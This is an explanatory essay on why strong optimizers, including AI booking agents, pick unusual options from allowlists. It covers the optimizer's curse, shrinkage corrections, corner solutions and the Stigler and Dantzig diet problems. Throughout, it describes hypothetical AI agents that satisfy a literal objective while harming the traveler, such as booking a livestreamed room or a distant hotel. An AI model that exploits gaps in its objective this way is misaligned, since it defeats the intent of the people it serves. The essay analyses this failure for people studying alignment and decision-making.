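# Why optimizers pick unusual options from approved lists, and what this means for allowlists

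## What does it mean to optimize within a permitted set?

An allowlist is a list of what someone may use or do, with everything else refused. Purchasing departments use allowlists for suppliers, network administrators use them for programs and addresses, and developers of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software) use them for tools. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines an allowlist as "a documented list of specific elements that are allowed, per policy decision". A blocklist instead lists what is forbidden and allows everything else. The older names for the two are whitelist and blacklist.

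An allowlist can permit things its author never thought of, even though it looks more cautious than a blocklist because it excludes anything its author forgot to mention. These unforeseen options matter most when whoever chooses from the list is searching hard for something.

An optimizer is any process that compares options by a numerical score and picks one of the highest. It may be a person, a market, an algorithm or an AI agent. The score only approximates an option's true value, which is how good the option is as judged by the people the list should serve. The permitted set contains every specific option that the list actually allows. Search strength is how far the optimizer's pick is from a random one, and is most simply measured by the number of options the optimizer compared.

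### Two hundred approved hotels

The US government has an allowlist of hotels. According to the General Services Administration's page *Fire safe hotels*, a 1990 law requires federal employees who need commercial lodging to stay in an approved, fire-safe place. The U.S. Fire Administration's *List of Approved Hotels and Motels for Federal Travelers* requires a hard-wired smoke alarm in each guest room and, in buildings of four or more stories, a sprinkler system in each room. Hotels register voluntarily, and the identification number they receive from the U.S. Fire Administration does not expire. "Approved" therefore means that the building met a fire standard, regardless of the hotel's price, location or rental terms.

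In a smaller, invented case, a firm approves 200 hotels and lets an assistant, human or software, book any of them, with instructions to minimize cost. Each hotel has about 30 combinations of room, rate and conditions, so on a given night the assistant can choose among some 6,000 offers. Each offer's score is its price, and the lowest price ranks highest. An offer's true value also depends on sleep, safety, privacy, distance to the meeting and whether the booking can be cancelled.

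Suppose one of the 6,000 offers resembles a real one from Fukuoka, Japan. ABC15's *This Japanese hotel room costs $1 a night*, a report by an American television station, describes an inn called Asahi Ryokan, where guests could stay in room eight for 100 yen a night, about a dollar, if they agreed to have their whole stay livestreamed. The camera sent no sound, the bathroom was out of its range, and guests could turn off the lights. The manager, Tetsuya Inoue, said the room had previously been the inn's least popular. Good Morning America's *This hotel is only $1 a night* (2019) adds that the idea was to make use of an old inn with few guests.

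An employee picked at random would never see the offer for the livestreamed room. They would book a standard room near the meeting at a chain they know, after glancing at the price to make sure accounting won't object. A careful employee might compare ten offers, read the conditions, and take the cheapest one that looked normal. If the livestreamed room were among the ten, they would probably skip it. An optimizer that compares all 6,000 offers by price books the livestreamed room. It has worked correctly and followed the rules, since the hotel is on the list and the price is the lowest.

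*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed a way to quantify such differences. The score, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one divided by the share of all options that rank at least as high as the pick. If half of the options rank at least that high, the pick scores 1 bit, and each further bit halves the share. An employee who ignores price will typically score near 1 bit. The cheapest of ten offers drawn at random typically ranks around the top eleventh, which is 3.5 bits, and the cheapest of all 6,000 scores about 12.6. A reader pointed out under the post that the measure depends heavily on the size of the space and ignores the number of trials. If the hotels added 6,000 luxury suites that nobody on a budget would look at, the same cheap room would gain a full bit.

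*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, illustrates the same contrast with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who picks at random is very likely safe, while someone who optimizes as hard as possible may end up choosing only among bad apples. The random picker doesn't need every apple to be good, but the optimizer depends on the quality of the one apple that ranks highest, and on what made it rank highest.

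### The words, the permitted set and the pictured cases

Someone writing a list of approved options can easily confuse its wording, the set it permits, and the options they had in mind. Here the wording is "any of these 200 hotels", the permitted set is the 6,000 offers that the wording allows, and the options in mind are perhaps a dozen ordinary rooms in ordinary hotels. When the writer reviews the list and finds it sound, they have usually checked the wording and those dozen rooms, but not the other offers.

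The permitted set can also grow while the list's wording stays the same. Inoue introduced the livestreamed room after taking over his grandmother's inn. If a firm had approved the inn a year earlier, the new offer would have entered its permitted set without anyone editing the list.

Legal philosophers have argued over a similar gap since 1958, when H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated an imaginary rule banning vehicles from a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts the debate. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications, such as ordinary automobiles, surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. Fuller replied with a case that seemed to belong to the core, a working military truck that a group of patriots wants to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. He thought it far from clear that the rule should exclude the truck, and concluded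 that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose. The park rule is a blocklist, but the same problem arises with allowlists. An author can make vague wording clearer, but the word "vehicle" already fits the truck well, and the difficulty is that the author had not pictured the case. The livestreamed room presents the same difficulty, since nobody doubts that the inn is a hotel. In either case a clerk could stop and ask what the rule was for, whereas a search that ranks offers by price has no such step.

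Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, describes the mistake in a form that closely fits the hotels. Someone considers a set of options and finds that the highest-scoring one, π₁, is also good by their own standard. They conclude that an optimizer will choose π₁ and that the result will be good. But the optimizer searches a larger set, which contains both π₁ and an option they did not consider, π₀. If π₀ scores higher, the optimizer takes it, and the fact that π₁ was good doesn't affect the outcome. Each step of the reasoning can be correct for the options considered, but it is an error to treat those options as the whole set.

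The same entry gives an example from 2009, when the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in a talk that an AI should maximize how much better it becomes at compressing its sensory data. He expected this goal to lead it to science and art. Yudkowsky answered in the question period that another plan would score far higher: build a device that encrypts very regular streams of ones and zeros, then reveals the key. Nobody built either machine, so the higher score is argued rather than observed. Still, Schmidhuber knew the proposed score as well as anyone, and his examples did not include this plan. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* offers the psychological guess that such omissions recur because people looking for ways to reach a goal automatically search among the ways they would like. Someone trying to imagine cheap hotel rooms, for example, will imagine ones they would be willing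 to sleep in.

Allowlists are one proposed way to address unforeseen maxima directly. Arbital favors drawing a conservative boundary around approved policies over searching the widest possible space minus some forbidden parts. A smaller space should hold fewer surprises, but another Arbital entry, *Goodhart's Curse*, warns that a strong optimizer may find any flaw in the boundary's definition. For example, the livestreamed room meets the definition of "approved hotel".

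### Unusual members

An option is unusual if it is rare under the reference distribution, which is how often each option would come up in the ordinary use that the list's author had in mind. For the hotels, a year of bookings by employees would be a fair estimate. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a similar idea. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, Taylor starts from a distribution over actions, written γ (gamma), which might weight each action by how likely a human is to perform it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of ways to quantify optimization, also assumes a default distribution, which describes what to expect if nobody acts or if someone takes a default action.

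An unusual member is then a permitted option that is very improbable under the reference distribution. It makes more sense to compare kinds of offers than individual offers, because there are thousands of offers and even an ordinary one, such as Room 412 at a particular hotel on a flexible rate with breakfast, is improbable. Standard rooms on flexible rates make up a large share of what employees book, while rooms with a live camera make up almost none.

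An unusual option can be a good one. In Go, the rules fix the permitted set of moves, and strong players' habits supply a reference distribution. The AI system AlphaGo played Move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone using that move at 1 in 10,000 and credits it with helping to win the game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. People can also find good unusual options, as Lee did when he won the fourth game with a move that Google DeepMind rates as equally improbable. But the aim in Go is to win, and the rules define winning exactly, whereas a travel budget does not define a good night's sleep. The livestreamed room still suits some travelers. Some of Inoue's guests told him that they did not mind being watched for a day,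 and if an exhaustive search gave the room to a traveler like them, that traveler would save nearly the whole price of a hotel.

### The claim

The claim to examine is that as search strength grows, the chosen member becomes less probable under the reference distribution, and that the less probable it is, the less assurance the author's check of ordinary cases gives about it.

One version of the first part is true by arithmetic. If only 1% of last year's bookings were at least as cheap as the assistant's pick, that pick can make up at most 1% of the bookings, because it belongs to that group. So if one measures search strength in bits against the reference distribution, a 10-bit pick has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024 in that distribution, whatever the hotels are like. The claim can be tested only if one measures strength another way, such as by the number of offers the assistant compares.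 A firm could do this by letting the assistant compare 1 offer, then 10, then 100, then all 6,000, and checking each time how often employees had made the same kind of booking.

The result might well contradict the claim that optimizers pick unusual options. Suppose a large chain offers the firm a discounted rate that no other hotel beats, and 40% of employees already book that room. The exhaustive search would then select the most common booking. Similar results should occur wherever ordinary users already pursue the same score fairly successfully. The claim is more likely to hold where people choose based on things the score omits, and where the permitted set is much larger than anyone can look through.

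For the second part, Taylor's result shows how quickly assurance can weaken. Suppose the author's check establishes that 1 ordinary booking in 1,000 ends badly. According to MIRI, a random choice from the top 10% of γ has at most 10 times the expected harm of γ itself, and a choice from the top 1% has at most 100 times. If the assistant draws at random from the cheapest tenth of ordinary bookings, then at most 1 in 100 will end badly, and if it draws from the cheapest hundredth, at most 1 in 10. For the cheapest thousandth, the limit is 1 in 1, which guarantees nothing. Every booking in that thousandth could be bad without changing the overall rate of 1 in 1,000. These limits are worst cases, and the cheapest bookings may be fine, but the author's check no longer gives grounds for thinking so.

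Writers on the subject give several independent reasons to expect strong search to end on unusual members of the permitted set, or to expect those members to be poor ones. When scores are estimates, the highest of many tends to be an overestimate (the optimizer's curse), and the expected error grows with the number of options compared. A score that keeps improving in some direction reaches its best value at the edge of the permitted set, away from most ordinary cases. Hard search can also widen the gap between score and true value until the score no longer tracks the goal (Goodhart's law), though *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites earlier work in which the outcome depends on how common extreme values are in the goal and in the gap. Finally, opponents adapt. For example, a hotelier who learns that the assistant always takes the lowest price might design an offer that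 wins on price and recovers the money in fees.

None of these makes harm certain. Arbital credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with a simple counterexample in which score and true value follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve in two dimensions) and rise together. The option with the top score will then probably be worth a little less than its score suggests, but it is still the best choice available. *Embedded Agency* gives a rough order in which the reasons begin to matter as optimization increases. Estimation error appears at low levels of optimization, the breakdown of a score far from ordinary cases comes later, and adversarial manipulation comes last. A firm that tests its list with an assistant comparing ten offers may therefore see only estimation error.

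## Why does picking the highest score favor the options judged least accurately?

The livestreamed room won because its price left out sleep and privacy. Suppose the firm fixes this by having the assistant estimate each offer's full value to the traveler in dollars, and that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for any given offer average out to zero. The offer with the highest estimate will still tend to be worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and argued that decision analysts did not appreciate it enough.

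If all offers are equally hard to judge, the traveler gets a good room that is somewhat worse than it seemed. But if the assistant judges some offers much less accurately than others, the poorly judged ones are overrepresented at the top of the ranking, which causes trouble for an allowlist.

### Why unbiased estimates disappoint

Smith and Winkler consider a decision maker choosing among several options. Each option has a true value μ and an estimated value V. The true value is what an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find, and the estimate comes from a more limited analysis. For example, the estimates might come from a $50,000 consulting job when working out the true values would cost millions. The decision maker takes the option with the highest estimate, and the disappointment is that option's estimate minus its true value.

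If the estimates are unbiased, the expected disappointment is zero for an option chosen in advance, such as the third on the list. But the decision maker chooses after seeing the estimates, and an option is more likely to get the highest estimate when its error is positive. The errors of the chosen options are therefore higher on average than the errors of all the options.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

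V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than V(w). Averaged over the errors, the right-hand side is zero, because b depends only on the true values and its estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side is the disappointment, so its average is at least zero, and it is more than zero whenever errors sometimes lift another option's estimate above b's. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the errors or whether they are independent.

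Smith and Winkler illustrate the size of the effect with three options whose true values are all zero and whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is usually too high, because all three fall below zero only one time in eight. On average it is 0.85. That average rises to 1.54 with ten options, 2.04 with 30, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. For the firm's 6,000 offers it is about 3.7, so if the errors have a standard deviation of $20, the best-looking of 6,000 equally good offers seems about $74 better than it is. The average grows slowly because very large errors are rare under a normal distribution. It would grow faster if the errors had heavy tails.

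Expected disappointment is largest when the true values are equal, since there is no better option for the search to find. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) shows it falling to 0.54 when the three true values are one unit apart, at −1, 0 and 1, and to 0.21 when they are two units apart. The original paper had reported 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in the simulation. Disappointment still shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but much more slowly than those figures suggested.

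Subtracting the best option's true value from the winning estimate reproduces the old figures, but the definition calls for subtracting the chosen option's true value. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies both quantities and shows that they differ by exactly the regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. In the three-option case, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the regret is 0.54 minus 0.22, or 0.32.

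Errors matter less when all options share them. Smith and Winkler give the example of development plans for an oil field, which all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good by a similar amount, and no plan wins because of it. When two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, the winner looks too good 75% of the time if the errors are independent. If the errors always agree, this falls to 50%, and the average disappointment is zero.

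The highest-scoring option may still be the best choice, even if its score is too high. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for options that differ in true quality but are all judged with the same accuracy. If half of the variation in scores comes from true quality and the errors have a standard deviation of one, the winner of 6,000 has an expected overestimate of about 2.6. By the same arithmetic, its true value is also expected to be about 2.6 above the average option's, and no other option has a higher expected value. A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, by a statistician who had found the same bias independently, stresses that the decision may be sound even though the forecast is too optimistic. But this reassurance depends on every option being equally hard to judge.

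### Five good options and five bad ones

In an example from Arbital, some options are judged much less accurately than others. Five options are each worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are unbiased. According to Arbital, a decision maker who picks the highest estimate will probably choose one of the bad five.

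The highest of the five good estimates averages about $12.30. To beat it, a bad option needs an error of about +$32, which is only a third of the error's standard deviation. Each bad option has a 37% chance of an error that large. The chance that all five bad options fall short is 0.627 to the fifth power, or just under 10%, so a bad option wins about 90% of the time. The average true value of the pick is 0.097 × $10 + 0.903 × (−$20), or −$17.10, while the average winning estimate is about +$99.

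Drawing one of the ten options at random would yield −$5 on average, which is better than choosing the one with the highest estimate. This is true even though the estimates contain information, since the good options have higher estimates on average.

Here, a high enough estimate is even evidence that an option is bad. An option estimated at $10 is good about 98% of the time, but one estimated at $20 is almost certainly bad, because a good option would need an error of five standard deviations to score that high. A 2012 model by Denrell and Liu, described in *A normative theory of luck*, has a similar reversal with a different cause. In the model, exceptional success arises mostly in settings where early luck snowballs, so the most successful can be less able than those just below them.

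Arbital's numbers are extreme, but a mild difference in accuracy is enough if the search is wide. Suppose the 6,000 hotel offers are all equally good, but the assistant's estimates for 60 of them (1%) have twice the usual error. The assistant compares some number of offers drawn at random and picks the one with the highest estimate. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that it picks one of the 60 is roughly as follows.

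| Offers compared | Chance that the pick is one of the 60 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 42% |
| 6,000 | 84% |

The winning estimate rises with the number of offers, and the larger an overestimate is, the more likely it is to come from a poorly judged offer. An ordinary offer looks three standard deviations too good about once in 740 times, and a poorly judged one about once in 15, a fiftyfold difference. At four standard deviations, the odds are about one in 32,000 and one in 44, a 700-fold difference. A firm that tested its assistant on ten offers at a time would hardly notice the poorly judged offers.

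Among equally good options, one that is judged accurately is less likely to get the highest score than one that is judged poorly. Arbuzov considers ten bidders for a prize that is worth the same to all of them, where the winner has usually overestimated its value (the winner's curse). If one bidder knows the exact value and bids it, that bidder wins only when the other nine all guess too low, which happens once in 512 auctions. Likewise, if the assistant scores ten equally good hotel rooms and knows the exact value of one, it picks that room only once in 512 times.

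A North Carolina scheme that rewarded schools for raising their test scores shows this pattern. Its highest honor was a place in the state's top 25. Schools in the smallest tenth won it 27% of the time, and schools in the largest tenth only about 1% of the time. The worst results also came from the smallest tenth, so the awards don't show that small schools teach better. A few unusually strong or weak pupils can move a small school's average a long way.

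### Why the options nobody pictured are often the least accurately judged

The argument so far is about options that are hard to judge, while the claim about allowlists is about unusual options. These properties are different but often go together, because people and models learn about options by seeing others choose them.

The simplest estimate is an average of past experience. The error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, a rule that Wainer's *The Most Dangerous Equation* traces to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1730. The number of reviews depends on how often employees book that kind of room, which is its probability under the reference distribution. If employees book one kind of room a hundred times less often than another, the firm might have four reviews of it rather than 400, and its estimate would have about ten times the error.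 For an offer that no employee has ever booked, the assistant has to extrapolate from photographs and from rooms it takes to be similar.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) makes a similar point about people. A decision maker who has rarely selected members of a group has less data for judging new candidates from it, so the estimates are noisier even when they are unbiased.

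More elaborate models can misjudge the same kind of option for a subtler reason. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) uses the example of assigning refugees to cities so that as many as possible find work. In a simplified version, there are two cities, A and B, and a single trait, such as schooling, that helps people equally in both, so it makes no difference who goes where. But almost everyone in the past went to B, so the data cannot show whether schooling helps everywhere or only in B. A regularized model, which keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise, attributes half of the effect to schooling in general and half to schooling in B.

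The model's predictions for city B are accurate, and since nearly all the data are from B, it passes any ordinary test of accuracy. Its large errors are all in city A, which is rarely used. There it puts the effect of schooling at half its real size, so it overrates the prospects of people with little schooling. An optimizer that uses the model sends those people to A, and the predicted gain does not exist.

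Unusual options tend to be judged less accurately, but there are many exceptions. An unusual offer can be easy to judge. For example, nobody had to estimate the price of the livestreamed room, which won because of what the score left out. A familiar option can also be hard to judge, such as a big hotel whose rooms vary widely. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* allows for cases in which the less common group is more predictable, because the difference in predictability comes from the candidates themselves and not from what the decision maker knows about them. If the assistant makes the same error on every unusual option, such as forgetting a tax, that error gives no single option an advantage.

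Picking the highest score can also favor the options judged most accurately. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) assumes a decision maker who knows how noisy each estimate is and ranks candidates by expected quality given that noise. This decision maker relies less on a noisy estimate and more on what was known beforehand, so candidates with noisy estimates get similar scores and few of them reach the very top. An optimizer that works this way tends to pass over unusual options, including the good ones.

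### Discounting the doubtful estimates

This is the remedy that Smith and Winkler propose, under the description "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the estimates, the decision maker writes down a prior, which says how good options of this sort usually are and how much they vary. Each estimate then counts only as evidence, and the decision maker ranks the options by what the prior and the evidence jointly imply. With normal distributions the adjusted value is

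α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean, where α = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate toward the prior mean. An accurate estimate has an α near one and hardly moves, while an estimate whose error is large compared with the real differences between options has an α near zero and moves almost all the way to the prior mean.

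Suppose the decision maker in the ten-option example has a perfectly fitting prior, with a mean of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15. For the good options, α is 225/229, or 0.98, so a winning estimate of $12.30 becomes about $12. For the bad options, α is 225/10,225, or 0.022, so their highest estimate, which averages $96, becomes −$2.80. To win, a bad option would now need an estimate of about $770, nearly eight standard deviations above its true value. A good option therefore wins practically every time, and the average true value of the pick rises from −$17 to $10.

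The adjustment can change the choice only because the estimates differ in accuracy. If every estimate had the same error, α would be the same for all of them, and the forecasts would become less extreme but keep their ranking. A reply to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that presents the Bayesian remedy, gives an example where the correction changes the decision. Each of ten boxes holds some gold coins and is labeled with the number of coins plus a random error. One box is labeled 50 and has no error. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels have large errors and range from 36 to 60. Someone who picks the box labeled 60 therefore gets 45 coins instead of 50.

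The remedy can also make the decision maker miss good options. If one of the five poorly judged options in Arbital's example were really worth $100, its adjusted value would average −$2.70, and the decision maker would pass it over. Someone who wants to find good unusual options needs better estimates of them.

The more serious objection is that the decision maker has to know the prior and the size of the errors, and several readers of the essay doubted that anyone does. Arbital's version of the objection is that a wide search will find any flaws in the prior or the assumed variances, just as it found flaws in the original estimates. In the ten-option example, the remedy achieves almost nothing if the decision maker thinks that the estimates of the bad options have a standard deviation of $10 when it is really $100. Then α for those options is 0.69 instead of 0.022, a bad option needs an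 estimate of only about $20 to win, and one of them wins 88% of the time.

Being right about most options also doesn't help much. Suppose the prior is the same, but there are 1,000 bad options beside the five good ones, and the decision maker knows the true error for 990 of the bad options and understates it for the other ten. The decision maker then picks one of those ten about 99% of the time and never picks any of the 990. Unusual options are likely to be among the ten, because a decision maker with little data about an option also has little data about how wrong the estimate might be.

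Arbital lists four conditions under which searching a very large set is tolerable: the searcher has a good prior and knows the errors, the estimates are very precise, the errors are mostly shared among the options, or the best options are better than the rest by more than the uncertainty. A firm that approves 200 hotels has no particular reason to think any of these holds for the oddest of the 6,000 offers its assistant searches.

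### What happens when people try to correct the bias

Companies that test changes to their websites often run into the optimizer's curse, because they launch the changes that did best in a trial and then expect the trial's results to last. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) tested corrections directly, using 167 experiments that Meta had run twice with the same change and a new sample of units. They compared corrected results from the first run with the outcome of the second. Raw results missed by an average of 1.280 thousandths. Corrections reduced this error modestly, by 12% with uniform shrinkage (to 1.121) and by 21% with the team's own hybrid method (to 1.012).

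Uniform shrinkage failed in some of their simulations. When a few true effects were far larger than the prior made likely, it shrank their estimates so much that the raw results were better. The hybrid method avoids this by shrinking estimates less the further they lies from the prior mean, so it barely corrects extreme ones. This makes sense for experiments of similar size, where an extreme result is probably real, but it would be a poor choice for Arbital's ten options. With the same prior as before, a bad option would win slightly more than half the time under the hybrid formula, because the extreme estimates it corrects least are the least trustworthy ones here.

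Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulated experiments and found that none was best throughout. Leaving the estimates uncorrected worked best when the options' true values differed a lot. When the values were nearly equal, cross-fitting was the best way to remove the bias. It uses half the data to choose a winner and the other half to estimate its value, then swaps the halves and averages the results. But choosing with half the data leads to the wrong choice more often. Berman and colleagues advise anyone who cares only about getting the best option to choose with all the data and no correction. However, their simulated options were all measured about equally accurately, so this advice does not carry over to a list where some options are much harder to judge than others.

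Splitting the data works when the errors are random noise, because a fresh sample has fresh noise. Bastani and colleagues show that it fails when the model itself is wrong. In the two-city example, a second model fitted to new refugees would have the same error for city A, so the imaginary gain would appear again. They also built a realistic simulation with 43 locations and 33,000 past refugees, in which no assignment could raise the overall employment rate. The standard method, using the same type of model as an influential study of refugee matching, still predicted a gain of around 60%. Published estimates of the gain for real refugees range from 22% to 75%.

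The simulation shows that the standard method would produce large estimated gains whether or not the published gains are real. Bastani and colleagues note that this does not show the published gains are false, and after they shared their criticism, the original research team checked its gains with a method that avoids the problem. The standard method is common. Of 55 papers from ten years of the journal *Management Science* that fitted a model, used it to optimize a decision and reported the improvement, 53 used a model to evaluate the result, and 35 of those used the same model for both steps.

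Adding more judges has a similar limit. A firm might have a dozen AI models rate every hotel offer and average their ratings. Arbuzov calculates that if the twelve models' biases have a correlation of 0.9 because their training was similar, averaging removes bias only as well as 1.1 independent judges would. It does reduce random noise to 29% of a single judge's, so the panel's ratings will change little from day to day. But an offer that all twelve models misread in the same way will stay at the top.

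Bastani and colleagues trust an alternative that counts only real outcomes. It uses past cases in which the actual choice matched what the optimizer now recommends, and gives more weight to the matches that were less likely. This works only if people have made those choices before, with known probabilities. If employees choose an option once in a thousand bookings, a firm with 5,000 past bookings has about five cases to use. The resulting estimate is unbiased, but usually too noisy to justify overruling a confident model. Bastani and colleagues point to work from 2025 that changes the search itself, either by looking for an improvement that the data firmly support, even if it isn't the largest one predicted, or by restricting the search to a simpler set of candidates.

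## Why does the best permitted option often lie at the edge of the set?

A strong search can pick a strange option even when it scores every option without error. Many scores keep improving as an option changes in some direction, so the best permitted option is the one furthest in that direction that the limits allow. That option lies at the edge of the permitted set, while most of the cases the list's author pictured lie further inside.

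### Why a linear score ends at a corner

A score is linear if each extra unit of a quantity always changes it by the same amount, as in a grocery bill. Wallingford and Masters (2025), in *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior*, give an example with two foods. Black beans cost $0.36 a serving and butternut squash costs $0.51. A 30-year-old woman needs between 18 and 45 milligrams of iron a day, which both foods supply, and between 700 and 3,000 micrograms of vitamin A, which only the squash supplies. On a chart with beans on one axis and squash on the other, the permitted diets form a parallelogram bounded by these four limits.

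The diet in the middle of the parallelogram has 10.7 servings of beans and 2.5 of squash, and costs $5.13. Removing a serving of beans saves 36 cents and breaks no limit. Once about five servings have been removed, iron is at its minimum, but replacing squash with beans still saves money. Removing a serving of squash saves 51 cents, and 13 cents' worth of beans replaces the lost iron. This swap lowers the bill until vitamin A reaches its minimum too. The diet is then at a corner of the parallelogram, with 6.30 servings of beans and 0.94 of squash for $2.75, and no permitted change lowers the bill further.

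The same happens with any number of quantities if the limits are linear and enclose a finite region. Every point in such a region is a weighted average of its corners, and under a linear score, the point's score is the same weighted average of the corners' scores. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so some corner scores at least as high as any other point. Similar reasoning applies to separate options, such as hotel offers. Under a linear score, an offer exactly midway between two others on every scored quality can tie with them but can't beat both.

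When an option consists of many quantities, the corners of the permitted set are very unlike typical points. Suppose there are ten quantities, each between 0 and 1, so that the permitted set is a ten-dimensional cube. In a uniformly random point, each quantity has a 10% chance of being within 0.05 of one of its limits. The chance that at least one of the ten is that close is 65%, but the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. Yet an optimizer maximizing a linear score that gives every quantity some weight picks a corner, where all ten are exactly at a limit.

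Comparing random points is a slow way to reach a corner. If the score is the sum of the ten quantities, the best of 6,000 random points has quantities that average only about 0.8. But anyone who knows the weights can reach the best corner without comparing any points, by setting each quantity to 1 if its weight is positive and to 0 if it is negative. A search that uses the structure of the problem can therefore be much stronger than the number of options it compares would suggest.

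### Quantities that the score ignores

The $2.75 diet provides 878 calories a day, but the woman needs 2,330. Neither the score nor the limits included calories, and removing beans lowered both the calories and the bill. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) describes the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine*. A system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables.

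When an optimizer ignores a quantity that trades off against its objective, it pushes that quantity to an extreme. Suppose the approved hotels are up to 25 kilometers from the meeting, and the price falls by $2 for each kilometer of distance. An assistant that minimizes price books a room 25 kilometers away and saves $50, even if each kilometer costs the traveler $5 in taxis and lost time, for a total of $125. It would book the same room if the price fell by only one cent per kilometer, saving 25 cents at the same cost of $125, because any saving, however small, lowers the price.

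If the price didn't depend on distance, the assistant might book a room at any distance from the meeting. If hotels near the meeting were cheaper, it would book the nearest one, an extreme that suits the traveler. Russell is therefore right to say "often". The danger arises when improving the score means giving up something the score leaves out, and scarce resources make this common. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources and an AI whose objective omits some of the things its user values. It derives the exact conditions under which endless optimization of any such objective makes the user's overall utility arbitrarily low.

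### The cheapest adequate diet

The two-food example is a small version of a problem that the economist George Stigler published in 1945, which was to find the cheapest diet that would keep a man adequately nourished for a year. Stigler had the prices of 77 foods and minimum amounts for calories and eight nutrients. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), a blog post that quotes Stigler's article at length, explains that he knew of no direct method to find the exact minimum. Instead, he eliminated foods that some combination of other foods could beat in every respect. Bassi (1976), in *The Diet Problem Revisited*, lists the five foods in his answer: wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. They cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices.

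Stigler came very close to the minimum. In 1947 the mathematician George Dantzig had just invented the simplex method, which moves from one corner to a neighboring one as long as the score improves. To test it, nine clerks with desk calculators worked on Stigler's data for a combined total of about 120 days. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that they found a minimum of $39.69, 24 cents below Stigler's figure.

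The cheapest diet contains few foods because it lies at a corner of the permitted set. With 77 foods, a corner is a point where at least 77 limits hold exactly. Only nine of the limits are nutritional requirements, so at least 68 must be limits that prevent the amount of a food from being negative. When one of these holds exactly, the amount of that food is zero, so the diet contains at most nine foods. Bassi solved the same problem in 1975 with 117 foods and 16 requirements, and the cheapest diet had seven foods. It met exactly seven requirements with nothing to spare, but provided 308% of the allowance for vitamin B12. Two kinds of flour made up two-thirds of its weight.

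In *The Diet Problem Revisited*, Smith (1961) minimized calories instead of cost. Smith started with almost 400 foods, removed those that were hard to buy, unpalatable or clearly worse than others, and imposed eight requirements. The best daily diet had four foods and 349 calories: 14 ounces of haddock, 40 lettuce leaves, 1.4 cups of turnip tops and nearly half a cup of wheat germ. The second-best diet had only 0.22 more calories and included 66 lettuce leaves. Maximizing calories would have given no answer, because the model didn't limit how much a person could eat.

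Stigler's diet is strange because it contains so much of so few foods. Leaving out most of the 77 foods is normal, since nobody eats that many in a day. Stigler wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". He noted that the low-cost diets of professional dieticians cost two or three times as much, because dieticians also considered taste, variety and the prestige of different foods. Such considerations keep ordinary diets away from the corner, but a score based only on price leaves them out. Stigler also pointed out that a slightly higher budget would buy much more variety, so the corner was only slightly cheaper than some far more normal diets.

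### Dantzig's filling diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor advised him to lose weight, and he decided to eat whatever a computer recommended. He entered data on more than 500 foods into the IBM 701 at the RAND Corporation, where he worked, and limited the diet to 1,500 calories a day. To avoid always being hungry, he set the computer to maximize fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water.

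The program's first answer was a slightly odd but conceivable menu that included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data listed vinegar as containing no water, so the program counted all its weight as filling. For that much vinegar to fit under the calorie limit, each gallon must have counted as three calories or fewer. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and ran the program again.

This time the menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four of them in a cup of hot water for breakfast and spat it out because it was pure brine. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig limited the bouillon to three cubes a day, and the next menu included two pounds of bran. After he limited the bran, the program returned almost the same menu, with two pounds of blackstrap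 molasses replacing the bran. His wife, Anne, then took charge. She said that the menus contained some good ideas but put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

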